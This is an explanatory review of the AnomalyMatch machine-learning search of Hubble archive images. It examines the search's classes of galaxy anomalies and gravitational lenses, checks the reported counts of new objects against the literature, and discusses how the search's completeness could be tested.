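Some rings form without a collision. In a galaxy with a central bar, for example, the rotating bar can gather gas at certain distances from the centre, where the gas forms stars. Astronomers are still working out how such rings arise. O'Ryan classed 12 galaxies as ordinary rings, using the test of a large gap in the disk with a ring around the outside. Faint spiral arms are easily mistaken for a ring, and Sreejith and Nichol rejected 13 of their ring candidates for reasons like this.

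A collisional ring forms when one galaxy passes almost straight through the middle of another's disk. The intruder's gravity briefly pulls the disk's stars and gas inward, and they rebound once it has moved on. *The Bullseye* (2025) describes the resulting wave, which moves outward through the disk, sweeps up gas and sets off intense star formation. The wave often leaves little gas in the centre.

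These rings are rare because they require a precise collision and fade quickly. *SN 2025adpq* (2026) estimates that they last less than about 500 million years, and *JWST's PEARLS* (2026) reports that they make up 0.01% of all galaxies.

O'Ryan looked for rings that were much brighter than ordinary ones, with a disrupted disk, a bend or other features in the ring, and preferably a second galaxy nearby. Two objects qualified. ESA/Hubble released an image of one, a mostly red galaxy in the constellation Boötes with a dark hole in the middle, bright spots around the ring and an arm sticking out on one side. The shape is consistent with a collision, but ESA/Hubble does not identify the other galaxy.

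Some published examples of collisional rings have turned out to be doubtful. *The Hubble Arp Galaxy Survey* (2025) took new Hubble images of galaxies on an established list and found that some did not look collisional. Of these, some were otherwise unremarkable galaxies with stable rings, and others had probably been distorted by a neighbour that passed without merging.

*SN 2025adpq* adds that astronomers need a spectrum to tell a collisional ring from a tidal tail or a ring produced by a gravitational lens. Neither of O'Ryan's finds appears in earlier literature, so their classification is based entirely on their resemblance to known examples.

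### Jets, bright cores and galaxies that are hard to place

Nearly every large galaxy has a supermassive black hole at its centre. Gas falling towards it heats up and can outshine the galaxy's stars. Astronomers call such a core an active galactic nucleus and normally recognise it by its spectrum. O'Ryan instead looked for a bright point at the centre of the galaxy and listed eight cases. A foreground star or a compact burst of star formation can look the same. The paper's text reports earlier literature for seven of the eight, but its table reports it for only four.

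Some of these black holes also launch jets, narrow streams of particles travelling close to the speed of light. Jets are common in radio and X-ray images but rare in visible light. O'Ryan found 13 galaxies with what looked like a small jet, or an object moving away from the core. A single image cannot show movement, so the classification depends on whether something narrow sticks out of the centre. A tidal tail or a thin background galaxy could look similar. Earlier papers confirmed active jets in only two of the 13, and O'Ryan identified the others by comparing them with known jets.

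O'Ryan applied the "high-redshift" label, which is a guess about distance, to 28 faint, disturbed-looking objects that were barely visible against the background. Galaxies look dimmer with distance, and at a redshift of 1 the expansion of the universe reduces a galaxy's surface brightness (its light per patch of sky) to one-sixteenth. A small, faint galaxy nearby can look similar. The seven objects that appear in earlier literature resembled known high-redshift galaxies, which mildly supports the label for the other 21.

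The 164 "odd" galaxies have irregular shapes that fit none of the other classes. Many are in clusters, where fast encounters can distort galaxies without merging them. Some are probably being stripped but lack the bow shock that O'Ryan required. O'Ryan and Gómez describe the examples they show as close to nominal, so a stricter classifier could have counted many of them as false positives.

### Which finds add to known samples

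The table compares the AnomalyMatch results with what O'Ryan and colleagues found in the 2023 search and with other published samples.

| Class | AnomalyMatch | 2023 search of the same cutouts | Other published samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 629 | 21,926 | typically a few thousand |
| Overlapping galaxies | 39 | 221 | about 2,000 |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 35 | 18 | 6,739 candidates |
| Ring galaxies | 12 | 6 | 33,993 candidates |
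| Clumpy galaxies | 11 | not listed | 100 to 1,000 |
| Galaxies with jets | 13 | 25 | tens |
| Collisional rings | 2 | not listed | 127 |

The mergers, overlapping galaxies and ordinary rings add very little to what astronomers already had. Some of the 629 mergers are probably already in the 2023 catalogue.

The jellyfish galaxies are harder to judge. O'Ryan and Gómez wrote in 2025 that samples rarely exceed 200, but according to Sreejith and Nichol, a search published in 2016 had already found 344 candidates in clusters and 75 elsewhere. Bellhouse and colleagues have 6,739 candidates, far more than the 35 found with AnomalyMatch, but their sample is less certain. In one cluster, experts agreed with only 63% of the volunteers' choices.

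All of Bellhouse and colleagues' clusters are also nearby, with redshifts below 0.06. Searches at higher redshift have typically found only about 100 jellyfish galaxies, so O'Ryan's 35 could be a useful addition if their redshifts show that they are distant.

Two collisional rings would be a small but useful addition to the 127 in the main catalogue, especially if they are far away, because earlier searches at higher redshift found only about 25 each. Sreejith and Nichol's seven from Euclid are a larger addition, although they also lack spectra.

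The jets would add the most relative to known samples, since visible-light collections of jets usually contain only tens of objects. Their labels are also among the least secure in the catalogue. Existing radio surveys would be a good first check, because jets are much easier to find at radio wavelengths.

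## Expert inspection: gravitational lenses, planet-forming disks and unclassified objects

Gravitational lensing accounts for 184 of the 1,339 images, or about one in seven. O'Ryan found 140 candidates in which a single galaxy acts as the lens, 39 arcs around galaxy clusters, and five lensed quasars. These three types look very different in a cutout 7.5 arcseconds wide.

### How large a lens looks

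Gravity bends light. When a massive galaxy lies almost directly in front of a more distant one, some light that would have passed to either side of Earth bends towards it, and an observer sees the distant galaxy in more than one place. If the two are perfectly aligned, the distant galaxy appears as a ring. The radius of this ring on the sky is the Einstein radius, θ_E. For a simple round lens whose density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, it is

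θ_E = 4π · (σ/c)² · D_ls/D_s

Here σ is the velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of a galaxy's stars along the line of sight. It is a measure of mass because stars move faster where gravity is stronger. For a cluster, σ is the spread in the speeds of its galaxies. D_s is the distance to the background galaxy from Earth, D_ls is the distance to it from the lens, and c is the speed of light. The ratio D_ls/D_s is close to 0 if the background galaxy is just behind the lens and approaches 1 if it is very far behind.

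A massive galaxy might have a velocity dispersion, σ, of 250 kilometres per second. With a distance ratio of 0.5, the formula gives an Einstein radius of 4.4 millionths of a radian, or about 0.9 arcseconds. A cluster with a σ of 1,000 kilometres per second, four times as large, has 16 times the Einstein radius at the same distance ratio, or about 14 arcseconds.

The galaxy's ring would be 1.8 arcseconds (36 pixels) across and would fit easily in an AnomalyMatch cutout. The cluster's ring would be about 29 arcseconds across, nearly four times the width of the cutout. A cutout centred on part of that ring would show a streak that curves away from a straight line by only half an arcsecond (ten pixels). O'Ryan therefore needed the wider view in ESASky to recognise many of the cluster arcs.

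Perfect alignment is rare. If the background galaxy is off-centre by a small angle β, the simple lens produces two images on opposite sides, at distances of θ_E + β and θ_E − β from the centre. With an Einstein radius of 0.9 arcseconds and an offset of 0.3, one image appears at 1.2 arcseconds and the other at 0.6. The outer image is about four times as bright as the background galaxy would be without the lens, and the inner one about twice as bright. Lensing stretches the outer image sideways into an arc. Astronomers call the fainter, inner image the counter-image, and finding one is good evidence for a lens. It can be hard to see because it lies closer to the bright core of the foreground galaxy. If β is larger than θ_E, there is no counter-image.

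### Spiral arms and other impostors

O'Ryan and Gómez expected spiral arms to be the main contaminant among their lenses. Spiral arms and lensed arcs both curve around the centre of a galaxy and can be about the same size. An arm usually winds outward from the middle of the galaxy, whereas an arc stays at roughly the same distance from the centre and isn't attached to anything. However, the faint inner part of an arm can disappear in a small, compressed greyscale image, leaving a detached curve. O'Ryan and Gómez also used differences in brightness between the arc and the galaxy to tell them apart, but these do not always help.

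Colour would help more, though it isn't decisive either. Most strong lenses are massive elliptical galaxies, which are smooth and reddish, while many of the galaxies behind them are blue with young stars. A blue arc beside a red elliptical is therefore fairly convincing evidence of lensing, especially as ellipticals have no spiral arms. The same contrast in a spiral galaxy is much weaker evidence, because spirals often have blue arms around a redder centre.

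Two of the images released in January 2026 illustrate this. One, in the constellation Horologium, shows a compact orange elliptical galaxy with a bright blue arc along its right edge. ESA/Hubble made the picture from observations in three filters, so it contains information missing from the greyscale cutout. The other shows a hazy, face-on spiral with a lumpy streak that curves around its core. In its collage caption, ESA/Hubble calls this lens "easily identifiable", but arcs are hardest to identify around foreground spirals, where they can be mistaken for spiral arms. Both captions present lensing as a fact, but without a spectrum or a model, the two objects are better described as candidates.

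Garvin and colleagues note that tidal tails and compact groups of galaxies, like spirals, can pass for weak lens candidates. They gave their top grade to systems with an image and a counter-image and, where colour was available, a clear difference in colour between the lens and the arc. Most of the candidates in their lowest grade had a single arc and no clear counter-image.

O'Ryan and Gómez did not grade their 140 lenses, so the count includes both strong and weak cases. If the 86 with no earlier literature were split in the same proportions as Garvin and colleagues' 198 new candidates, about 20 would be almost certain, 32 highly probable and 34 possible. This estimate is rough because the two searches selected their candidates differently.

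Volunteers in Garvin and colleagues' project had probably already seen the images containing most of the 86, since the project covered nearly all the long exposures from the same camera. The volunteers may have overlooked small arcs in their much larger pictures, which would be a real success for AnomalyMatch. They may also have noticed some of these objects but not thought they were lenses.

### How 219 lenses became 140

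The lens count changed a great deal between the first preprint and the journal article. O'Ryan and Gómez reported 219 lenses in the preprint. According to the version history of their public catalogue, they revised the list "based on feedback from community" for the version they submitted to the journal. The journal received the manuscript only eight days after the preprint went online.

| Class | First preprint | In earlier literature | Journal article | In earlier literature |
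|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational lens | 219 | 81 | 140 | 54 |
| Nominal galaxy | 87 | 33 | 163 | 60 |

The revision removed 79 of the preprint's lenses, or 36%. The number of nominal galaxies rose by 76 and no other class changed, so nearly all the rejected lenses must have been reclassified as nominal galaxies. The other three did not reappear in any class, which is why the classes in the final table add up to 1,336, while the preprint's add up to 1,339.

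More than a third of the first lens list was removed after other astronomers looked at it, which is the best available evidence of how reliable one person's lens classifications are. The remaining 140 should be more reliable because people have now checked them for obvious mistakes, but those checks probably relied on the same kind of images and not on new observations.

Of the 81 lenses that the preprint marked as referenced, 27 were later rejected and reclassified as nominal. An earlier reference doesn't establish that an object is a lens, since a paper can list a galaxy's position and brightness without calling it one. The 54 referenced lenses in the final table may therefore not all be confirmed.

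The journal article's abstract correctly gives 86 new lens candidates, but a list of contributions in its introduction still gives the preprint's figure of 138 (219 minus 81).

The training set may also contain mistakes, because O'Ryan and Gómez chose its 63 lenses by shape alone. Both versions of the paper give this number, so they apparently did not retrain the network after revising the catalogue. If about a third of the 63 were also ordinary galaxies, the network learned from some 20 false lenses and would have ranked similar spirals too high. They do not say how many of the 63 were among the rejected objects.

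### What it takes to confirm a lens

A spectrum gives the most direct test of whether an arc is a lensed background galaxy. If the arc has a much higher redshift than the galaxy it curves around, it must be a background object. If the redshifts are nearly the same, it is probably a spiral arm or a tidal tail. The arc is faint and within an arcsecond or two of a much brighter galaxy, so astronomers often measure the galaxy's redshift but not the arc's.

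The second test is a lens model. Astronomers assume a distribution of mass for the foreground galaxy, calculate how it would bend light, and trace each part of the arc back to where the light came from. They adjust the mass until all the images lead back to one plausible background galaxy. In the earlier example, the galaxy's velocity dispersion and the distances give an Einstein radius of 0.9 arcseconds. An arc 1.2 arcseconds from the centre should have a counter-image on the other side, 0.6 arcseconds from the centre and about half as bright. If a deep enough image shows nothing there, either the model is wrong or the arc is not lensed. Real galaxies are not perfectly round, so their models have more adjustable parameters and make less simple predictions.

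The redshifts are also needed to measure mass. An Einstein radius of 0.9 arcseconds implies a velocity dispersion of 250 kilometres per second if the distance ratio is 0.5, but about 320 if the ratio is 0.3. Garvin and colleagues estimated Einstein radii by drawing a circle centred on each lensing galaxy and touching the arc. O'Ryan and Gómez could do the same with their images, but would need the distances to convert those radii into masses.

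*The AGEL Survey Data Release 2* (2025) describes spectroscopic follow-up of lens candidates that neural networks had found in images from ground-based telescopes. Of the candidates observed, 96% turned out to be lenses. However, astronomers tend to spend scarce telescope time on the most promising candidates, so this result doesn't imply that 96% of the 86 new Hubble candidates are real.

There seem to be no published spectra or lens models for those 86 as a group. A later search with the same tool, using images from the James Webb Space Telescope, found one lens from the Hubble catalogue again. *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam using AnomalyMatch* (Dima, O'Ryan and colleagues, 2026) lists it within 0.8 arcseconds of its position in the Hubble catalogue. Four experts gave it the highest grade, and a spectrum puts the foreground galaxy at a redshift of 0.646. This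 supports the classification, although the list gives no redshift for the arc. This lens already had a reference in the Hubble catalogue, so it provides little evidence about the new ones.

### Arcs around clusters

O'Ryan and Gómez kept the 39 cluster arcs separate from the 140 galaxy lenses. Nineteen of the arcs (49%) were already in the literature, compared with 39% of the lenses. The higher share for arcs makes sense because astronomers often point Hubble at massive clusters to study lensing, and a long arc is hard to miss in a full-size image.

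Arcs are harder to count than lenses because one long arc can appear in more than one cutout. For example, the ends of an arc that covers one-sixth of a ring with a radius of 14 arcseconds are about 14 arcseconds apart. The removal of duplicates merged only images within 10 arcseconds of each other, so cutouts centred on the two ends would both remain. O'Ryan and Gómez therefore checked in ESASky that each of the 39 was a separate arc. They do not report how many clusters the arcs belong to. One cluster can produce several arcs, either from different background galaxies or from multiple images of the same one, so there may well be fewer than 39 clusters.

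Establishing even one arc takes considerable work. *Discovery of a gravitational arc candidate at photometric redshift 1.4* (2026) reports an arc in public James Webb images of the cluster MACS J0308.9+2645. The arc's brightness in several filters suggests a redshift of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.7, which puts it well behind the cluster. Measuring its brightness as if it were a single point would have suggested a much higher redshift, but Hubble had detected the arc in blue light, which ruled that out. An existing model of the cluster predicts that the arc is magnified about ten times and has no counter-image, and none is visible. Even with this evidence, the paper calls the arc a candidate and lists a spectrum and a new lens model as the next steps. O'Ryan and Gómez relied on appearance for the 20 arcs that had no earlier literature.

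### Five lensed quasars and what they say about unfamiliar objects

A quasar, a very bright galaxy core, is so compact that a lens usually splits its light into separate points instead of stretching it into an arc. A perfectly round lens produces two points, but an elongated one can produce four, arranged around the foreground galaxy in a pattern called an Einstein cross. The light in each image takes a different path to Earth, and some paths take longer, so when the quasar flickers, the change appears in one image days or weeks before another. Astronomers can combine these delays with a lens model to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. O'Ryan and Gómez put the number of known lensed quasars at fewer than 200 and, in a CERN Courier article, the number with four images at fewer than 50.

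The five lensed quasars in the Hubble results each have four images, and all were already known. O'Ryan and Gómez did not expect any new ones, since discoveries of lensed quasars are usually published. The quasars are more interesting as a test of whether AnomalyMatch can find a kind of object missing from its training set.

According to the journal article, the network gave a high score to a lensed quasar in the first rounds of training, when the training set contained none. O'Ryan and Gómez added that quasar to the labelled anomalies, and the retrained network then found four more. The CERN Courier article instead says that the model identified all five without any lensed quasars in its training set, and that this validates the model's ability to generalise. If the journal article is right, only the first quasar supports that claim, while the other four show that one labelled example can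 be enough to find similar objects. Astrobites mentions only a single quasar image that the network flagged without training, which fits the journal's account.

It is also unclear how much the first quasar differed from the images used to train the network. O'Ryan and Gómez suggest that lensed quasars may share features with objects in the training set, such as the arcs of lenses or the multiple bright regions of mergers. A cross of bright points around a galaxy looks more like a merger with several cores than an ordinary spiral. AnomalyMatch does not always generalise to a new class, as shown by the ring galaxies it missed in tests.

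O'Ryan and Gómez became more cautious about AnomalyMatch's ability to detect unfamiliar types of anomaly between the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they wrote that it "excelled" at detecting anomalies for which it had no examples. In the journal version, they wrote instead that it detected several such types, and added that anomalies with fundamentally different shapes from those in the training set "would likely be missed". This is because the network learns which visual features separate the labelled anomalies from the labelled nominal images, and its training does not reward a high score for an image merely because it is unlike all the others.

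The caveat is hard to reconcile with the more ambitious claims for the tool. The same journal article says in its conclusion that AnomalyMatch will uncover anomalies with completely new morphologies, and ESA/Hubble's release suggests that AI tools like it may find things never seen before in the universe. AnomalyMatch might do so if the new object looked somewhat like a merger, a lens or another trained class, but there is no good reason to expect it to find an object that looks like none of them. A fair test would be to remove every example of one class from the training set, retrain the network and check where known members of that class rank. O'Ryan and Gómez have enough labelled mergers and lenses to do this, but do not report doing so.

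### Edge-on planet-forming disks

Young stars often have a disk of gas and dust in which planets can form. When the disk is edge-on to Earth, its dusty middle blocks the star's direct light. Some starlight still reaches Earth by bouncing off dust on the disk's upper and lower surfaces, producing two bright lobes with a dark lane between them. Many of these disks also have a jet at right angles to the lane. The edge-on view shows how thick the disk is and how far the dust has settled towards the middle, an early step in planet formation. In a disk seen from above, the star's glare makes faint structure much harder to see.

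Planet-forming disks with a visible dark lane are rare because they must be seen nearly edge-on. If disks are randomly oriented, only about one in six lies within 10 degrees of edge-on. They also have to be close. A disk 300 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance would span about 2 arcseconds in the nearest large star-forming regions, some 460 light-years away. In the Orion Nebula, at about 1,300 light-years, it would span 0.7 arcseconds, or 15 pixels. At 5,000 light-years it would cover only four pixels, too few to show a dark lane.

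These disks were the original target, but the final list includes only two, both already in the literature. ESA/Hubble's release misleadingly says that the team "discovered" examples of edge-on disks. O'Ryan and Gómez attribute the lack of new disks to the shortage of suitable Hubble images and to the inclusion of the known disks in the training set.

Two disks in the results is a surprisingly low number, even for known disks, since the 2023 search by O'Ryan and colleagues found nine. The journal article calls the two "further" disks, so at least the three that started the new search seem to be missing from the list. O'Ryan and Gómez may have left out the disks they used for training, although they apparently did not leave out the lensed quasar. Alternatively, the final network may have ranked some of the known disks below the top 5,000, because by then most of its labelled anomalies were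 mergers and lenses. That would be a drawback for anyone looking for one rare type of object while also labelling other interesting finds. The scores of the nine known disks would show which explanation is right, but O'Ryan and Gómez do not give them.

### The 43 objects without a class

O'Ryan, who specialises in galaxies, could not classify 43 of the objects from small greyscale images. ESA/Hubble's release calls them perhaps the most intriguing of all, but "unclassified" reflects only one astronomer's inspection. O'Ryan and Gómez say that some may not be galaxies and may belong to types of object in which they have limited expertise. An astronomer who studies nebulae or young stars might recognise a few of them immediately.

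The paper suggests that many of the 43 unclassified objects look like jellyfish galaxies, with signs of gas being stripped away, but are not in a dense cluster, which was one of O'Ryan's conditions for that label. It describes others as having curved shapes that fit none of the classes. Stripping is plausible for some of the objects, but candidates outside clusters are often something else. A galaxy with a one-sided tail and no obvious companion, for example, could be the remains of a merger.

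None of the 43 appears in earlier literature, whereas about 40% of all 1,339 objects do. This difference is mostly a result of how O'Ryan sorted the images, so it is little evidence that the 43 are something new. When a paper described an object, O'Ryan used it to choose a class, and so would have moved any object with a useful paper out of the unknown group. The lack of literature shows that astronomers have not studied these objects, perhaps because they are faint or nobody had noticed them.

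Only one of the 43 has received much public attention. ESA/Hubble released an image of a galaxy in the constellation Cetus with a small, blotchy disk at its centre. Two arcs of light connect the top of the disk to the bottom, one curving out to the left and the other to the right, with an open lobe inside each. ESA/Hubble calls it a "bi-polar galaxy" of unclear type, and O'Ryan and Gómez compare it to the Starship Enterprise. One fairly ordinary possibility is an outer ring pinched in at two points, a shape that some galaxies with central bars have. The image alone isn't enough to tell whether this is right. A map of how the stars and gas move would be a better test, since material in a ring should orbit the centre in a regular way.

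The Cetus galaxy and the other 42 all ranked near the top, so the network must have detected something in them that resembled its labelled anomalies. Most are therefore more likely to be unusual products of familiar processes, such as collisions and stripping, than a new kind of object. The 2023 search also left some sources unclassified. Its public files, *Data for: Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives*, list them separately. They come from the same cutouts, and some of the 43 may be among them.

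O'Ryan and Gómez added images of the 43 unclassified objects to their public catalogue in July 2025, after comments from the journal's referee, so that other astronomers could try to identify them. In March 2026 they wrote in CERN Courier that all 43 were still unknown, and no identification seems to have appeared since.

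## Checking the literature: how many anomalies were real and how many were new

The January 2026 announcement claimed that the search found nearly 1,400 anomalies and that more than 800 of them were new. The research paper supports a smaller number for each.

### Adding up the anomalies

ESA/Hubble reports nearly 1,400 anomalous objects at the start of its release, but later in the same release says that more than 1,300 of the sources O'Ryan and Gómez inspected were "true anomalies". ESA used the round figure of 1,400 in a headline.

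The paper contains no count of 1,400. Removing duplicates left 1,339 images, and O'Ryan judged 163 of them to be nominal. That leaves 1,176 anomalies, the number O'Ryan and Gómez give in their introduction and in the notes to their public catalogue, so "nearly 1,200" would have been accurate. By the paper's own numbers, the figure of more than 1,300 true anomalies is wrong, because it would be correct only if the 163 false positives were anomalies.

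| | ESA/Hubble's release | Text of the paper | Sums from the paper's class table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images after de-duplication | not given | 1,339 | 1,336 |
| Anomalies | "nearly 1400", and more than 1,300 | 1,176 | 1,173 |
| False positives | not given | about 10% | 163 (12%) |
| Unreferenced objects | more than 800 | 811 (about 65%) | 852, or 749 without the false positives |

The sums from the class table are low by three because three of the lenses rejected after the first preprint are missing from it.

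The number of new objects is a bigger problem. According to the table, 484 of the 1,336 objects have earlier literature and 852 do not. However, 103 of those 852 are ordinary galaxies that the network ranked too high, so they are not discoveries. That leaves 749 unreferenced anomalies, so if the table is right, the claim of more than 800 new anomalies is too high by at least 50.

The 811 in the paper's text matches neither sum and is 61% of 1,339, not the stated 65%. The table gives 64% with or without the false positives, so the stated percentage is about right and 811 is the inconsistent figure. O'Ryan and Gómez already gave 811 in their first preprint, where the table implied 855 unreferenced objects, or 801 without the false positives. A revised preprint gives 810 in its conclusion.

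The first preprint also gave 1,176 anomalies, but its table listed only 87 nominal images, which would have left 1,252 anomalies. The text and the table evidently did not match from the start. In both versions, the introduction describes all 1,176 anomalies as "newly found", but the final table lists earlier literature for 424 of them. The public catalogue gives a class and a literature status for every object, so recounting its main file should show which figures are right.

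### The false-positive rate

False positives make up 163 of the 1,339 objects, or 12%, slightly more than the 10% given in the text. The share was about 6% in the first preprint and nearly doubled because other astronomers questioned the list of lenses. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report a similar review of the mergers, by far the largest class. If one in ten of the 629 mergers also turned out to be ordinary, the share would rise to 17%.

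Most of the false positives are very small sources that might be merging but show too little detail to tell. Others are star fields, or image faults that line up with a star. O'Ryan and Gómez reasonably argue that many of these images are unusual compared with the rest of the collection, even if astronomers have little use for them. These images still count as errors, because AnomalyMatch is meant to learn what its user finds useful.

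At least one of the finds, a lensed quasar, was also a training image. If all 375 labelled anomalies are in the final list and O'Ryan still judged them anomalous, then all 163 false positives are among the other 964 images, a false-positive rate of 17%.

Even 17% is good for a search of nearly 100 million cutouts, but it applies only to the very top of the ranking.

### How the authors tested for novelty

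O'Ryan and Gómez counted an object as unreferenced if they searched SIMBAD, followed up in ESASky, and found no publication linked to a source within 3 arcseconds.

This is a sensible first check, but narrower than the one O'Ryan used two years earlier. For the 2023 catalogue of interacting galaxies, O'Ryan and colleagues searched within 5 arcseconds, an area nearly three times as large. They also searched three databases: SIMBAD, the NASA Extragalactic Database (NED), and VizieR, a library of the data tables that accompany astronomical papers. A faint galaxy might appear in one of those tables but have no entry in SIMBAD.

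ESASky does not fill this gap completely. Garvin and colleagues, who used it to check their lens candidates, explain that it takes its papers from SIMBAD. Searching it for papers therefore mostly repeats the first step. But it also shows other catalogues and a wider view of the sky, which can help a person notice that an object is part of something well known.

The small radius matters most for large objects. A circle with a radius of 3 arcseconds covers only half the area of a cutout. If the cutout is centred on a clump in a galaxy's outer arm, the galaxy's official position may lie outside the circle. For a cluster arc, a paper may give the position of the cluster's centre, far outside the cutout. For some mergers, O'Ryan and Gómez found the literature only when they widened the view in ESASky. They do not say whether they did this for every object.

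The 3-arcsecond limit for matching objects to papers was also smaller than the 10-arcsecond limit for removing duplicates. Two cutouts 8 arcseconds apart counted as one object, but a paper about a source 4 arcseconds away was treated as being about a different object. Each choice is defensible separately, but together they make a known object more likely to appear new.

The meaning of "referenced" is also unclear. The notes to O'Ryan and Gómez's catalogue define a referenced object as one that had already appeared in the literature. In the journal article, a note under the sample table defines it as one they used the literature to classify. Under the second definition, a galaxy discussed in a paper that didn't describe its shape could be marked unreferenced. According to the article, the odd galaxies have no literature to help classify them, but the class table shows 60 of the 164 as referenced.

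New anomalies can also be miscounted as known, because a galaxy listed in a large survey counts as referenced even if nobody had noticed its shape. The 2023 catalogue by O'Ryan and colleagues gives an idea of how often this happens. Of its 50 printed sample entries, 16 have references, and seven of those cite the same 2007 paper. All seven lie in the COSMOS survey field, so the paper is probably a bulk catalogue of that field. Some of the 424 referenced anomalies may therefore be known sources that nobody had identified as anomalies.

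Garvin and colleagues checked their lens candidates more thoroughly. They looked them up in ESASky and NED, read the Hubble proposals to see which had been targets, and asked the 96 astronomers who had led the other observations whether they had published the objects. Of the 417 candidates, 219 (53%) were either targets or already published. In the AnomalyMatch search, 54 of the 140 lenses (39%) had references. If 53% of the 140 were also known, the number of new candidates would fall from 86 to about 66. The comparison is rough, because volunteers looking at large pictures may notice more of the bright lenses that astronomers had targeted. But O'Ryan and Gómez do not report asking the observers, who would know about some unpublished objects.

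### Unpublished, unseen and unconfirmed

Someone may already have seen an anomaly that has no publication. Every cutout in the search is centred on an entry in the Hubble Source Catalogue, so software had already detected and measured a source at each position. The astronomers who requested the images may have noticed some of the anomalies and had no reason to write about them. O'Ryan may also have seen some while inspecting 27,720 candidate systems from the same cutouts for the 2023 catalogue.

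In that earlier paper, O'Ryan and colleagues found no references for 14,404 interacting systems, but they explicitly declined to claim them as discoveries because the systems had always been in the background of other people's observations. They also did not claim that the systems were especially interesting, since most were probably faint galaxies that nobody had been studying. The same caution would suit the AnomalyMatch results, especially the mergers, but O'Ryan and Gómez refer to "new objects that we have discovered".

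The publicity used stronger wording. NASA correctly says in the body of its article that more than 800 objects had never been documented in the scientific literature, but writes in the summary that hundreds "had never been seen before". Scientific American put "never-before-seen" in its headline and called the objects "previously undiscovered". Its article quotes a press statement by Gómez but no outside astronomer.

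Whether an object has been published is also a separate question from whether it has been confirmed. Two galaxies joined by a long bridge of stars are almost certainly interacting, even if no one has written about them. A short arc beside a spiral galaxy may still be only a candidate after appearing in five catalogues. The literature check shows at most that O'Ryan and Gómez found about 750 unusual-looking objects and no paper about them in SIMBAD.

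Few outsiders have commented on these numbers. The fullest independent account is an Astrobites article by Anavi Uppal, an astronomy doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Uppal is cautious about the class labels but repeats the 65% figure, describes all 1,339 images as anomalies, and takes the lack of references to mean that other researchers had not found the objects. Criticism from unnamed astronomers had the most effect, leading to the removal of 79 lenses. Their comments are apparently not public, so it is hard to know whether they checked the whole lens list or only the cases that caught their attention.

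### Overlap with earlier searches of the archive

The earlier catalogues made from the same archive are the most obvious places to look for the new mergers and lenses. O'Ryan and Gómez took their cutouts from the 2023 project and cite its paper, but they do not report comparing their finds with its catalogue. They do not cite Garvin and colleagues' lens search. However, they thank Sandor Kruk, a co-author of both earlier papers, for feedback on the manuscript, so they may have discussed the overlap with him privately.

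Comparing the 1,176 anomalies with these earlier catalogues would be easy. Astronomers can search the 2023 catalogue by position in VizieR's *Interacting galaxies from HST archives*, and Garvin and colleagues' lens candidates in VizieR's *Hubble Asteroid Hunter. II*. Free software can match either table against the anomalies in minutes.

The SIMBAD search would have caught the overlap if SIMBAD had linked each galaxy in the 2023 catalogue to that paper. Apparently it had not. In the 2023 catalogue, 34% of the interacting systems had earlier references, as did 34% of the AnomalyMatch mergers (212 of 629). With those links, the share among the AnomalyMatch mergers should have been noticeably higher, unless the two sets hardly overlap.

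The overlap is probably large, because both searches used the same cutouts and favoured galaxies with tidal tails and distorted disks. O'Ryan and colleagues estimated that their strict score threshold lost about half of the interacting galaxies. If about half of the AnomalyMatch mergers passed that threshold, roughly 200 of the 417 "new" ones were already in O'Ryan and colleagues' public 2023 catalogue. The real number could be higher, because the most conspicuous mergers should have passed the threshold more easily, or lower, because later steps removed more systems from the catalogue. Either way, 417 is probably a substantial overestimate of the number of mergers that were in no earlier catalogue.

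Some of the 86 gravitational lenses that O'Ryan and Gómez report as new may well also be on an earlier list. While checking candidates for the 2023 catalogue, O'Ryan set aside 189 lenses, 125 of which had no references at the time, and the team released them separately. These lenses came from the same cutouts as the 86. Smaller classes may well overlap too. The 2023 project set aside 129 unreferenced overlapping galaxies, 15 galaxies with jets and 13 jellyfish galaxies, while the AnomalyMatch table has 13, 8 and 18.

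The overlap with Garvin and colleagues' 198 new lens candidates is harder to predict. People searching the same images often find different lenses. Garvin and colleagues compared their results with the earlier search by Pawase and colleagues, which had covered some of the same images, and found only seven lenses in both. They attribute this partly to different methods and partly to different standards for what counts as a lens. Without a comparison, nobody can say how many of the 86 the volunteers had already found.

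### How many anomalies the search missed

O'Ryan and Gómez did not measure the completeness of their search. It must have been low for mergers, since they found 629, only 3% as many as the 2023 catalogue contains. This is mainly because they stopped after 5,000 cutouts, and it doesn't mean that the network ranked the rest badly. There is no comparable figure for lenses and rarer objects.

The simplest way to measure completeness is to look up known objects. O'Ryan and Gómez could take the 189 lenses from 2023, leave out any that were in the training set, and check where the others rank. If 140 lenses remained and 70 of them were in the top 5,000, completeness for lenses of that kind would be about 50%. Comparing the results with earlier catalogues would also give a better count of new objects. This method would tend to overestimate completeness, because known lenses are probably easier to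 find than unknown ones.

Estimates of the completeness of Garvin and colleagues' search can depend heavily on the method. They could not measure completeness properly because their images differed in depth and filter. Instead, they scaled a forecast for ESA's Euclid telescope down to the area of their search, which gave about 300 detectable lenses. They had found about 240 in images from the two comparable cameras, which would suggest a completeness of around 80%. But they had recovered only four of the 16 lenses that Pawase and colleagues considered secure, or 25%. Neither figure is reliable by itself, because the forecast depends on assumptions about the lenses and the images, and 16 lenses are a small sample.

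Simulated objects allow a more controlled test. Garvin and colleagues describe how Space Warps, a volunteer project devoted to lenses, mixes simulated ones in with its real images. The organisers know where the simulated lenses are, so they can measure how many the volunteers find and give more weight to the more skilled volunteers. A similar test of AnomalyMatch could work as follows:

1. Choose several thousand ordinary galaxies from the Hubble images, including some spirals.
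2. Calculate how each galaxy would bend the light of a background galaxy, and add the resulting arc to the original image with realistic blur and noise.
3. Turn the result into a greyscale, compressed cutout in the same way as the real ones.
4. Score the cutouts with the final network, and count how many score higher than the real cutout in 5,000th place.
5. Mix these high-scoring cutouts with real ones and have O'Ryan classify them all without knowing which are simulated.

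The last step matters because the person can reject a lens that the network found. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 simulated lenses reach the top 5,000 and O'Ryan recognises 270 of those 300. The network's completeness is then 30%, and the whole search's completeness is 27%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points. If the 140 lenses in the catalogue were all real, the cutouts would contain about 520 lenses (140 / 0.27).

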